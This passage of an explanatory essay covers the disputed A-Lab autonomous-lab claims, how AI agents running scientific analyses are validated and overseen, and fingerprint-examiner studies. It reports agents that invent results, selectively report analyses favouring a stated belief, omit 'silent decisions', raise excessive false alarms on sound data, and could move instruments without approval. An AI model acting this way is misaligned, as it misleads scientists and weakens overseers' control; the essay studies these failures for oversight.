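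The team dropped radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and any composition listed in a large set of published recipes or in a handbook of inorganic substances. That left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of them would survive in air, and from these the team chose those whose ingredients were easy to get. There were 58 targets in the original paper and 57 after the correction.

For each target, a machine-learning model trained on 33,343 published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it. Szymanski and colleagues give the example of MgNi(PO₃)₄ in the supplement to *An autonomous laboratory*. The first recipe used the most common source of each element. The second adapted the recipe for BaMg₂(PO₄)₂, replacing barium carbonate with nickel oxide, because the model rated that compound as the most similar known one with a different recipe. Another model predicted a baking temperature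 for each recipe, and the predictions averaged about 900 °C.

Robots then weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes, dried the slurry and loaded it into a furnace, which held its temperature for four hours. After the sample cooled, they ground it and scanned it in an X-ray machine for eight minutes.

### How the software reads a diffraction pattern

X-rays scatter off the evenly spaced layers of atoms in a crystal and reinforce one another only at certain angles. Bragg's law gives those angles:

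λ = 2d × sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and the detector records a peak at the angle 2θ. Every crystal has its own set of spacings and therefore its own set of peaks. A powder that contains several compounds, or phases, gives all their peaks at once, often overlapping.

The A-Lab's software analysed each X-ray diffraction pattern in two steps. First, a neural network identified the phases in the sample. The team trained a separate network for each target, using simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds made from the same elements. The program ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and took the most common answer. It used the share of versions that agreed as its measure of confidence.

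The second step was Rietveld refinement. A program calculates the whole pattern that a proposed mixture would produce, then adjusts the mixture's details, such as the size of each crystal's repeating unit and the proportion of each phase, until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. In most laboratories a crystallographer guides this process. In the A-Lab a second machine-learning program chose the adjustments, and the team trained it to lower a misfit score in as few steps as possible:

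Rwp = √(Σ w × (measured − calculated)² ÷ Σ w × measured²)

The sums run over every point in the scan, and w is usually 1 ÷ the measured count, because larger counts vary more by chance.

This score can hide the errors that matter most. If the proposed mixture misses a small peak completely, so that the program predicts 100 at ten points where the detector counts 200, the error adds 10 × 100² ÷ 200 = 500 to the top sum. If it gets a tall peak slightly wrong, so that the program predicts 9,300 at ten points where the detector counts 10,000, the error adds 10 × 700² ÷ 10,000 = 490. These errors affect the score almost equally, but the first may mean that the powder contains a compound nobody has identified, while the second is usually harmless. Leeman and colleagues argue that no value of Rwp alone can show that a structure is even approximately right, and that an expert has to look at the plot.

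The refinement program had also had little testing. The team trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide, where it recovered the correct proportions of 56% and 44%. The A-Lab's targets covered 33 elements and 40 types of structure, and many samples held unexpected by-products. In Swofford and Champod's terms, the validated range was one simple kind of mixture, and almost everything the A-Lab made fell outside it. The program could also stretch or shrink a crystal's repeating unit by up to 10% before a safeguard reset it, so the peaks of a wrong structure could shift a long way to match the measured ones.

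### A new recipe after each failure

The A-Lab counted a synthesis as a success if its software found that the target made up more than half the powder. If none of the first recipes reached that level, an algorithm called ARROWS³ took over. It assumes that solids react two at a time, records which pairs have reacted, and looks for a route that leaves plenty of energy for the final step.

It worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉. Five recipes led to a mixture of calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. Forming the target from that mixture releases only 8 meV per atom, too little for the reaction to proceed. A sixth recipe went through a different intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which left 77 meV per atom to drive the reaction. At 1,000 °C, this recipe gave a powder that was 75% target. CaFe₂P₂O₉ was also the only A-Lab compound whose analysis the critics accepted without objection.

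The cycle was biased toward false successes, however. The A-Lab tried again after a wrongly reported failure and could correct the mistake, but a wrongly reported success could end the search for that compound. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about six for each target. If the software mistook 5% of failed powders for the target, the chance of at least one false success in six attempts at a compound that never formed would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The chance of a false positive also grows when brain researchers run many tests at once.

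Mistakes could also spread from one target to another. The software stored each reaction it identified and skipped later experiments when the stored reactions appeared to predict their outcome. The team designed ARROWS³ to keep running, though less efficiently, when the software had not fully identified a product.

### What people did and checked

People set the filters for choosing targets, loaded the ingredients, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with breakdowns. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, about 3.9% of operations had a fault, and 89% of the faults were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. The affected task paused until someone intervened, usually by following step-by-step instructions the team had prepared.

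The check on identifications was less strict. If the automated refinement fitted a pattern badly, an analyst examined it by hand. If the analyst suspected that atoms had swapped places in the crystal, she refined the pattern again with a version of the target in which those atoms were mixed. The team counted the result as a success if the crystal had the target's basic structure and overall composition, and much of the later dispute is about this rule.

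Researchers also retried eleven failed targets by hand, either baking them at higher temperatures or grinding the powder and heating it again, and two worked. The researchers did not refine every claimed success by hand until they prepared the correction.

### 41 new compounds, or none

The original paper reported a success rate of 71%, or 41 of 58 targets. The two compounds finished by hand raised the total to 43, or 74%, though Leeman and colleagues give 78%. Seven of the 43 were "partial successes", in which the target made up less than half the sample.

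Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised the first objections in a series of posts on X, as da Silva and colleagues recount. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a detailed review. They did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them by digitising the plots in the supplement, which they admitted was far from ideal. They found significant problems with 42 of the 43 compounds. Among the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, they found four kinds of error, and many samples had more than one.

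| Error | Samples affected (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very badly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where several measured peaks have no explanation |
| The structure in the refinement is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, refined with its metal atoms mixed |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | Five lead-antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s |
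| The ICSD already lists the compound | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, reported in 1993 |

The five lead-antimony oxides are relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the team had made three compounds as predicted, a success rate of 5%, but found that other scientists had already reported all three. The team could not have known about one of them, CaFe₂P₂O₉, because mineralogists described it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in 2023, after the A-Lab's team had submitted its paper.

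Their main criticism was that the team had asked whether the predicted compound could explain the pattern, but had not seriously asked whether known compounds could explain it as well or better. If known compounds would produce the pattern just as readily, it has what DNA analysts call a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence for the predicted compound.

### The missing assumption: mixed atoms in Mg₃NiO₄

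Most of the errors came from assuming that the crystals were ordered. Each entry in the Materials Project assigns each position in the crystal to one kind of atom, but in many real materials, two elements share the same set of positions more or less at random, which crystallographers call compositional disorder.

Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example, and one of the two compounds that researchers finished by hand. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the structure of table salt, with repeating units of almost the same size, 4.214 and 4.172 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) In the predicted compound, nickel always takes the same one of every four metal positions. The layers of metal atoms therefore alternate between half nickel and all magnesium, repeating about every 4.2 ångströms. By Bragg's law, this spacing should produce a peak at about 21.1° with X-rays of the usual wavelength,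 1.54 ångströms.

If the nickel and magnesium atoms are scattered at random, every layer contains the same mixture on average. The waves from neighbouring layers then cancel at 21.1°, and the peak disappears. The measured pattern had no peak there. The team's published structure file for this compound also had mixed atoms, so the team had replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version that fitted the data.

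That disordered material was not new. Chemists have studied mixtures of magnesium and nickel oxide for decades, and the corrected supplement cites a 1992 paper that covers this composition. The size of the repeating unit supports the same conclusion. It normally changes in proportion to the composition (Vegard's law), so the measured value of 4.2031 ångströms gives a nickel share of

(4.2140 − 4.2031) ÷ (4.2140 − 4.1718) = 0.26

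which is close to the quarter that the researchers put in. The A-Lab's own list of learned reactions even includes magnesium oxide and nickel oxide combining to form MgNiO₂, the known disordered compound that Leeman and colleagues matched to this sample.

The database leaves out disorder because the standard method of calculating energies, density functional theory, cannot put a quarter of a nickel atom in one position. It also works out stability at absolute zero, whereas the researchers heated this sample to 1,000 °C. At high temperatures random mixing is favoured, because there are so many more random arrangements than ordered ones. The free energy gained per metal atom is

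−kT × [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero and x is the share of nickel. With x = 0.25 at 1,000 °C (1,273 kelvin), this comes to about 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom once the oxygen is counted. The calculated gain from forming the ordered compound was only 11 meV per atom. Unless mixing itself costs a good deal of energy, the furnace will produce the disordered version.

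Methods for modelling disorder have existed since the mid-20th century, but they take more computing power. As far as Leeman and colleagues knew, the Materials Project used none of them.

Someone who knew about this assumption could have checked Mg₃NiO₄ in a minute by looking for the peak at 21.1°. Other compounds would have been harder to check. For MgTi₂NiO₆, order changes only the heights of the peaks, and only slightly. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, order adds a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

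### What the correction conceded

In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues first acknowledged that their claims of novelty had been "subject to misinterpretation" and explained that they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". They also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake and so was not new even to the platform.

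| Account | Targets | Made by the A-Lab alone | Made, including human help | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 58 | 41 | 43 | All |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 58 | 2 | 3 | None |
| Correction, 2026 | 57 | 36, with 4 inconclusive | 38, with 4 inconclusive | No longer claimed |

The critique and the correction both use the number 36, but for different groups. Leeman and colleagues counted the samples that the team had reported as more than half target compound, including the two that people finished by hand. The correction reaches 36 by subtracting from the A-Lab's 41 the compound that was in the training data and four that X-rays alone could not settle.

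"Misinterpretation" is a generous word. Leeman and colleagues had already answered this defence in 2024, when they wrote that it made the title and abstract highly misleading. The team's screening also suggests that it had hoped for really new compounds, because it checked candidates against a general handbook of inorganic substances as well as a set of published recipes. Known compounds probably got through that check because chemists write the formulas of disordered materials differently. A search for MgTi₂NiO₆ would miss a paper about Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃, which has the same composition.

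The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for most of the targets, so the claim of novelty was far from true. The table below sorts the supplement's entries by outcome, and "made" includes the four inconclusive compounds and the two that people finished by hand.

| | Made | Not made | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report of the same or a related compound | 38 | 6 | 86% |
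| No earlier report found | 4 | 9 | 31% |

The A-Lab did much better with materials that chemists already knew how to make, which is unsurprising because those materials can certainly be made. Its headline success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it would make unknown compounds, which is what it was built to do.

In the team's favour, the recipe software worked without those earlier reports. Working out how to make a known compound without its recipe is a fair test of such a system, and in one way a better one than making a new compound, because chemists can check the answer. If the team had presented the 17 days as a validation study on materials with known structures, it would have had a respectable result and faced much less criticism.

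The original claim still circulates despite the correction. A summary under the abstract in PubMed Central's copy of the paper still gives the result as "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets". Da Silva and colleagues use the A-Lab as a cautionary tale, but later in the same article they praise a 2023 autonomous laboratory project by Szymanski and colleagues as a model of human validation that found previously unreported compounds. They may mean another paper by the group, but the description fits the A-Lab.

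### What the two sides still dispute

The correction did not settle whether the A-Lab had made the claimed materials. For the manual re-analysis, the team used the original scans to check whether any known phase could explain the peaks as well as the target did. In 36 of the 40 cases, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. This re-analysis, which reviewers examined for *Nature*, is stronger evidence than the automated fits and uses better data than the critics had.

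But "the target" still includes disordered versions of it. Leeman and colleagues reject that because order affects a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so making a disordered crystal does not confirm a prediction about an ordered one. They seem to be right, since people look for new materials because of their properties, and a battery designer who asked for the predicted compound would want the predicted structure.

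Whether the A-Lab made Ba₂ZrSnO₆ depends on the definition of success. Leeman and colleagues fitted the sample's diffraction pattern with four known substances. One of them, BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, made up 21% of the sample and has the same composition as the target, but with the tin and zirconium mixed. The sample would fail the A-Lab's rule that the target must make up more than half the powder, but it could count as a success if any detectable amount of a disordered target is enough. Leeman and colleagues consider it a known compound among leftover ingredients.

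Some of the disagreement is about evidence. The team found no earlier report of four of the compounds that the A-Lab made or may have made: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. These are the best remaining candidates for discoveries, though they are not necessarily the four that the correction calls inconclusive. Leeman and colleagues considered the fits for the last three too poor to prove anything. They also noted that CaNi(PO₃)₄ would give almost the same pattern as a known nickel phosphate, so the scan could not show that any calcium had entered the crystal.

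An elemental analysis would help settle such cases, and societies such as the American Chemical Society require one for new materials. The supplement describes one only for a failed sample, to find out where its phosphorus had gone. The team estimated the composition of suspected mixed compounds from the size of the crystal's repeating unit, as it did for Mg₃NiO₄. This method is reasonable for a simple oxide but less convincing for a crystal with five elements.

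The critics' case also has weak points. They worked from digitised plots, did not offer a full alternative refinement for every compound, and said their fits were not definitive. In many cases they showed that evidence for the predicted compound was missing, not that the compound was absent, although whoever claims a discovery has to supply the evidence for it.

### Who could have caught it

The authors included experienced materials scientists who could have examined any pattern and withheld any claim. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had both causal power and epistemic access, which the Queensland project scientists and the users of brain-imaging software did not. But nobody seems to have had the job of trying to prove the A-Lab wrong. The paper's statement of contributions lists who worked on the hardware, the recipe models, the refinement program and the filters for choosing targets,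 but lists nobody as having checked the identifications or searched the older literature.

It was always clear who was responsible. The paper's author contributions statement names Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder as the two who conceived and supervised all the main aspects of the project. They were also the corresponding authors, whom readers contact with questions. Both signed the correction, which came almost 26 months after the paper. Neither they nor *Nature*'s reviewers had stopped the original claim from being published.

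Outsiders could find the problem because the team had published a refined pattern and a structure file for every success. Leeman and colleagues noticed several of the swapped structures by comparing these files with the Materials Project's entries. Most brain-imaging groups had kept no comparable records, and the makers of DNA software had released their code only under pressure.

Checking everything by hand would have slowed the A-Lab considerably, since it produced about 21 samples a day. Leeman and colleagues warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to do the analysis. But a crystallographer could have prevented the false claim by checking, before the paper went out, only the 41 patterns that the team reported as successes.

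## AI agents that run scientific analyses

The A-Lab's software put every X-ray pattern through the same two steps, whereas an AI agent can also choose the steps. An agent is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, running in a loop. The model takes in a request, picks a tool or writes some code, runs it, and uses the output to pick the next step, until it produces a report. Engineers call the software around the model a harness. It passes the messages, keeps the records and limits what the model can do.

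A fixed program makes the same assumptions every time. FSL assumed a bell-shaped correlation in every study, so Eklund and colleagues could expose the fault by running it repeatedly. An agent might use random field theory in one run and a permutation test in the next for the same scans and request.

*NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for geographic data that is designed to choose the order of its steps to suit each case. It works from 21 written guides, known as skills, which set out what to consider and which safeguards to apply. A researcher approves the research idea and any synthetic data before the analysis, and the written findings afterward.

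### The same data, a different answer

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 agents that independently analysed the same New York Stock Exchange data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be true if share prices rose, but someone who received only one of the reports would not know about the other. For four of the six hypotheses, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned more than three times the standard error that a typical agent reported.

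The choice of method also depended on the model. 87% of the agents running Anthropic's Sonnet used one family of statistics to measure market efficiency, and every agent running its Opus used another. A laboratory that upgrades its model could therefore change its method without anyone deciding to. Keeping the model and settings fixed doesn't solve the problem, because *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that output differed even between runs with identical settings.

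In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave their agents less freedom by fixing the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models. An AI auditor reviewed the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining analyses still disagreed. In one dataset, the estimated effect of watching television news on how closely people's policy views matched their ideology ranged from negative to positive. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods and ways of calculating the standard error.

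A stated belief can also bias an agent's analysis, even when nobody tells the agent to cheat. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one. Agents given opposite beliefs began with nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and they then tended to report models that supported their belief. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to people's attitudes.

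Reviewers mostly did not catch this bias. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 they were given. The experts saw a summary about as detailed as a published methods section. Most of the analyses were defensible as described, but the bias lay partly in the 99 models that each agent had left out.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If 6 of 200 logged analyses matched or exceeded the reported effect, m would be 0.03, and a reader should ask why the researcher chose that analysis. The m-value is only as reliable as the set of analyses used to calculate it, and *When AI Analysts Disagree* found that agents never proposed some of the choices that human researchers make.

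A laboratory can validate a fixed program by testing it on known samples, since it can expect the program to treat the next sample the same way. To validate an agent, it has to run each known sample many times and look at the spread of answers. It also needs the code the agent wrote, because the report may leave out choices made in that code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents software that compares the code of many analyses with their written reports and lists "silent decisions", choices that appear in the code but not in the text. An example would be dropping every incomplete record without reporting it.

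### X-ray absorption at the Advanced Photon Source

Another approach is to give the agent fewer choices. Staff have begun to use agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois that produces intense X-rays for visiting scientists. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tested, fixed programs do all the calculation while the language model plans, explains and checks the work. One of its examples is Dr. XAS, an assistant for X-ray absorption spectroscopy.

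In this technique, a scientist raises the energy of the X-rays until they can knock an inner electron out of the element under study, and the absorption jumps. The shape of the jump indicates the element's chemical state. At higher energies, the escaping electron's wave bounces off neighbouring atoms and returns, which creates ripples in the absorption curve. The spacing of the ripples gives the distance to the neighbours, and their height gives the number of neighbours.

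| Step | Who or what does it | What the scientist should see |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a plan | Agent | The proposed steps, the range of data to fit and the values to hold fixed |
| Load and normalise the spectrum, extract the ripples | Fixed code | The plots that specialists normally use |
| Calculate the ripples that a proposed arrangement of atoms would produce, and fit them to the data | Fixed code | Fitted values with uncertainties, measures of fit, and residuals (the measured curve minus the fitted one) |
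| Explain the result | Agent | Warnings about what depends on the fixed values |
| Accept the result, or change a setting and rerun a step | Scientist | All of the above |

The fixed values deserve the most attention. The height of the ripples from one group of neighbours is proportional to

N × S₀²

where N is the number of neighbours and S₀² is a correction, usually between about 0.7 and 1, for what happens to the electrons left behind in the atom. The height alone reveals only the product. If the product is 5.4 and the agent sets S₀² at 0.9, the atom has 6 neighbours. If it sets S₀² at 0.77, the atom has 7. The fitted curve is the same in both cases, so the residuals are too, and a scientist who looked only at the quality of the fit could not tell which was right. She has to know that someone or something chose S₀², and she can then check it against a compound whose structure she knows.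 Dr. XAS attaches a warning about this value to its results.

The fit range matters because it limits how much the data can reveal. Specialists estimate the number of independent pieces of information as

2 × Δk × ΔR ÷ π

where Δk is the range of electron wave number in the fit and ΔR is the range of distances. With Δk of 9 per ångström and ΔR of 2 ångströms, the data contain about 11 independent values, enough to fit seven unknowns. If the agent narrows the ranges to 6 and 1, the number falls to about 4, and a fit with seven unknowns means nothing, however closely it follows the curve.

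Fixed code doesn't remove the agent's influence, then, but it reduces it to a few settings that a specialist can read in a minute.

### Widening autonomy in stages

Du and colleagues want the agent's freedom to grow gradually, an approach they call progressive autonomy. A scientist first asks only for a plan. She then approves particular tool runs, looks at the intermediate results, changes a limit or a fit range, and reruns only the affected step. They propose a similar order for the whole facility. Agents would start by reading records and measurements, then propose changes for staff to review, and only after that carry out selected procedures with authorisation.

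The paper gives no test results for Dr. XAS, so the case for this design rests on reasoning. A facility could get evidence by having the agent analyse reference compounds repeatedly. It could then let the agent skip an approval only if its settings and answers had stayed correct across runs.

Changes to the written procedures also need control. An agent may propose a change after an experiment, but Du and colleagues would put it into use only after testing, expert review and a new version number, with a way to undo it. Writing procedures down could also limit deskilling somewhat, because new technicians could learn from the same text as the agents. *Teaching an LLM agent to fit XRR curves with X-Ray Calc 3* (2026) describes how an expert's method for fitting X-ray reflectivity curves became a text that gave a reason for each decision to accept or reject a fit. Agents then tested it blind,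 with only the text, the fitting program and one measured curve.

People disagree about how firmly an agent's limits need to be enforced. Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory-AI venture LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that scientists should set the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks and interpret the results. He advises adding a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Du and colleagues think the limits should also be built into the control software, because the model may misapply instructions. Their position is safer, and Cong himself warns that AI systems sometimes exceed their limits.

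### Tests of agents' analytical judgement

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 203 tasks built from public life-science data. Some datasets had planted faults and others were sound, and the instructions did not reveal which.

| Level | Tasks | What the agent had to do | Evaluations with a perfect score | Highest average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
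| 1 | 79 | Decide whether the data were fit to use | 60.8% | 86.1 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 2 | 102 | Analyse the data and deal with any traps | 34.2% | 81.7 (Claude Opus 5) |
| 3 | 22 | Propose a hypothesis and defend or revise it under criticism | 0.6% | 72.8 (GPT-6 Astra) |

A perfect score is a strict test, and on average the best agents got much of the work right. Their mistakes matter more to an overseer than their totals. One trap involved a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA, which covers long stretches of the genome. The standard software looks for narrow peaks by default. With that setting, it runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete, but it splits the long stretches into fragments and underestimates how much of the genome carries the mark. Brain researchers who kept FSL's default threshold made the same kind of mistake.

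Agents sometimes noticed a problem and then drew conclusions that didn't fully allow for it. In 126 (30%) of the 425 analyses where an agent earned full marks for recognising the problem, it earned only half marks for reflecting the problem in its conclusion. An overseer who finds a limitation mentioned in a report can't assume that the conclusions fully allow for it.

Agents also raised many false alarms, accepting sound data in only 19 of 64 evaluations. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one of its eight sound datasets. If 90 of every 100 datasets in a laboratory are sound and an agent objects to 70% of those, it will raise 63 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. No more than about one alarm in seven will be worth following up, and staff will soon stop reading them. The test included only eight sound datasets per model, so the rate is uncertain, and agents may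 do better in ordinary work.

An agent could do well on one task and badly on another. GLM-5.3, a model released for anyone to run, scored 100 for checking protein data and 3.5 for analysing experiments that switch genes off. Agents therefore have to be validated separately for each task. Huang and colleagues also scored each level separately, so their results don't show how often an early mistake would remain at the end of a whole project.

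### Two research questions, two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that an agent could not look up the answers, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade what it produced. One question was about controlling the personality a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model differ from the data it learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers.

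The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Both agents used less than half of their budgets.

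The agents did not hide or misrepresent results, and they dropped attractive claims when an experiment contradicted them. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings when they should have started again. A supervising scientist who read those reviews on the second day could have redirected the work.

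This evidence comes from two questions, and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5, which could change the result. For now, an overseer can focus more on whether the agent chose a sensible experiment than on whether its code runs.

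### When results arrive faster than people can read them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms for oversight. The paper is about research on AI itself, but the terms suit any laboratory. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. The gap is calculated from achieved oversight rather than capacity because an organisation can have the staff to check its results and still not ask them to.

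In Miao and colleagues' experiment, an analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that rate, an agent working around the clock would produce 96 analyses a day for about $161. If a scientist needs an hour to check each one properly and works eight hours a day, she can check 8, leaving 88 unchecked each day. To keep up, she could spend only five minutes on each. If her laboratory required her signature on every report, its records could show that a human had reviewed every analysis even if she had not checked them all properly.

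Automation affects both the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may make fewer errors than people as they improve, keep fuller records, and take over routine work, which gives scientists more time to check results. But automation may also erode scientists' skills, and managers may employ fewer scientists. The net effect depends largely on what a laboratory does with the time it saves. If it uses that time to start more analyses, the demand for oversight rises without any increase in capacity.

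### A map of a hundred papers

One response is to help people decide what to read. FARS, an automated research system, ran for more than 417 hours from February 2026 and wrote over 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built a tool for looking at the first 103 of them together. It works in four steps:

1. It places the papers on a map, with similar papers close together, to show which subjects the system is working on.
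2. It extracts criticisms from the papers' AI-written reviews, sorts them into categories that a person has checked, and shows which ones occur together and whether they become rarer over time.
3. It compares weak papers with better ones. Weak comparisons with existing methods and missing statistical checks were more common in the low-scoring papers.
4. It plots each paper's novelty against its review score, so that a scientist can start with the papers that are high on both.

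Comparing many papers can reveal a fault that no single paper would show, such as the same missing check in forty papers. AIMC's ranking of papers is less reliable. It calculates novelty from how rare a paper's keywords are. A keyword found in only one paper counts as 1 and one found in twenty counts as 0.05, so a misspelt word would make a paper look original. The review scores come from an AI reviewer, and about three-quarters of them lie between 5 and 6, so small differences decide which papers appear promising. The choice of reviewer can also change the result. One of the AI tools used by Kirgis and colleagues recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily.

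Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound, and experts have not yet evaluated the tool. A laboratory that uses it should also read a random sample of papers, including low-ranked ones, to find out what the ranking misses.

### Results that a machine can check

Some results need much less reading. In mathematics, an author can write a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small part of this program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, however long the proof is and whether a person or an AI wrote it. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. Many came with formal proofs, and the company said the others could contain errors. A mathematician can therefore concentrate on the manuscripts without a formal proof.

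Proofs that pass still need some human attention, because the kernel checks the formal statement but not the paper's description of it. In Lean's natural number type, for example, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. A proof that a − b = 0 would then show only that a is no larger than b, though a casual reader would think it showed that they were equal. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, but those are usually far shorter than the proof.

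No program can check an analysis of a spectrum or a survey as completely as a proof checker can check a proof. A program can confirm that the code runs and that the numbers in the report match its output, but it cannot derive from axioms that S₀² should be 0.9 or that trading volume should be measured in dollars. Laboratories can still have machines check more of the work by using fixed code for the calculations and planting samples with known answers. Their scientists can then spend their time on the remaining choices.

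### Who answers for the result

At a facility like the Advanced Photon Source, a visiting scientist publishes the result, the staff provide the instruments and programs, and an outside company may supply the language model. Du and colleagues set limits on the software, including that an agent's account of its work does not authorise an action or prove that it succeeded, and that the instrument's own controllers ultimately determine what the instrument does. These limits are sensible, but people still have to answer for the programs and what they produce.

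The visiting scientist is the natural person to answer for the published claim, since Du and colleagues leave interpretation to scientists and she decides whether to publish. She can fairly answer for the fit range and the fixed values if the tool showed them to her, but not for a fault in the fitting code or a change to a written procedure that staff approved before she arrived.

Those belong to the facility, which also has to make sure that someone can intervene. One of its programs, BAIT MCP, passes agents' commands to instruments and has no approval step. Its developers left approval to the harness so that staff would see every request in one place. If the people who set up the harness assume that BAIT MCP asks for approval, an agent can move equipment without anyone's approval. The facility needs a named staff member who has checked the whole chain from agent to instrument.

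The supplier, which controls the model but never sees the sample, should be responsible for telling its customers when the model changes. The facility must do the same when it substitutes a model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that a harness could switch to a backup model when the main one is unreachable, provided that it informs the user or asks for approval. That condition is essential because Sonnet and Opus agents measured market efficiency very differently.

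If a visiting scientist will be responsible for a result after she goes home, the facility should give her her data, a log of every tool run, and the exact versions of the model, programs and procedures that produced the result.

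## Experiments on whether reviewers notice a tool's errors

A scientist who approves an AI agent's fit protects her results only if she notices when the fit is wrong. Researchers have measured how well people notice such errors by giving them a tool's output with some of it altered and counting their mistakes. Fingerprints and medical scans suit these experiments because the researchers can know the right answer.

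### Shuffling the fingerprint candidates

Fingerprint search systems give examiners a list of candidates ranked by similarity. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the list influences the examiner's judgement. The full figures are in Dror and Wertheim (2011), *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, a report to the US Department of Justice.

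The 23 examiners were all qualified to testify in court. They made the comparisons as part of their normal work, without knowing that they were in a study. The researchers chose 160 marks of medium or low quality and searched for each one in a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints, which gave lists of 10 or 20 candidates. They prepared five versions of every list. One lacked the true match, and the others had it first, near the top, near the bottom or last. Different examiners received different versions, and each had to call every candidate a match, an exclusion or inconclusive. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

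About half of the lists contained the true match, and examiners missed it in 502 of 1,832 cases (27.4%). The match's position on the list made little difference by itself. Examiners missed 26.2% of the matches at the top and 26.3% of those at the bottom, and the somewhat higher rates in between could have been chance. They did spend more time on a print at the top than on the same print lower down, and they missed more matches when they compared quickly. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match further down the list than one at the top, but this difference faded when they took longer.

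Examiners also made 49 false identifications in the 55,200 comparisons, a rate of 0.09%. In 37 of these, the examiner had named more than one match in the same list, probably through a slip with the mouse. The other 12 amount to one in every 4,600 comparisons, or about one in every 300 searches, because a search involves 15 comparisons on average.

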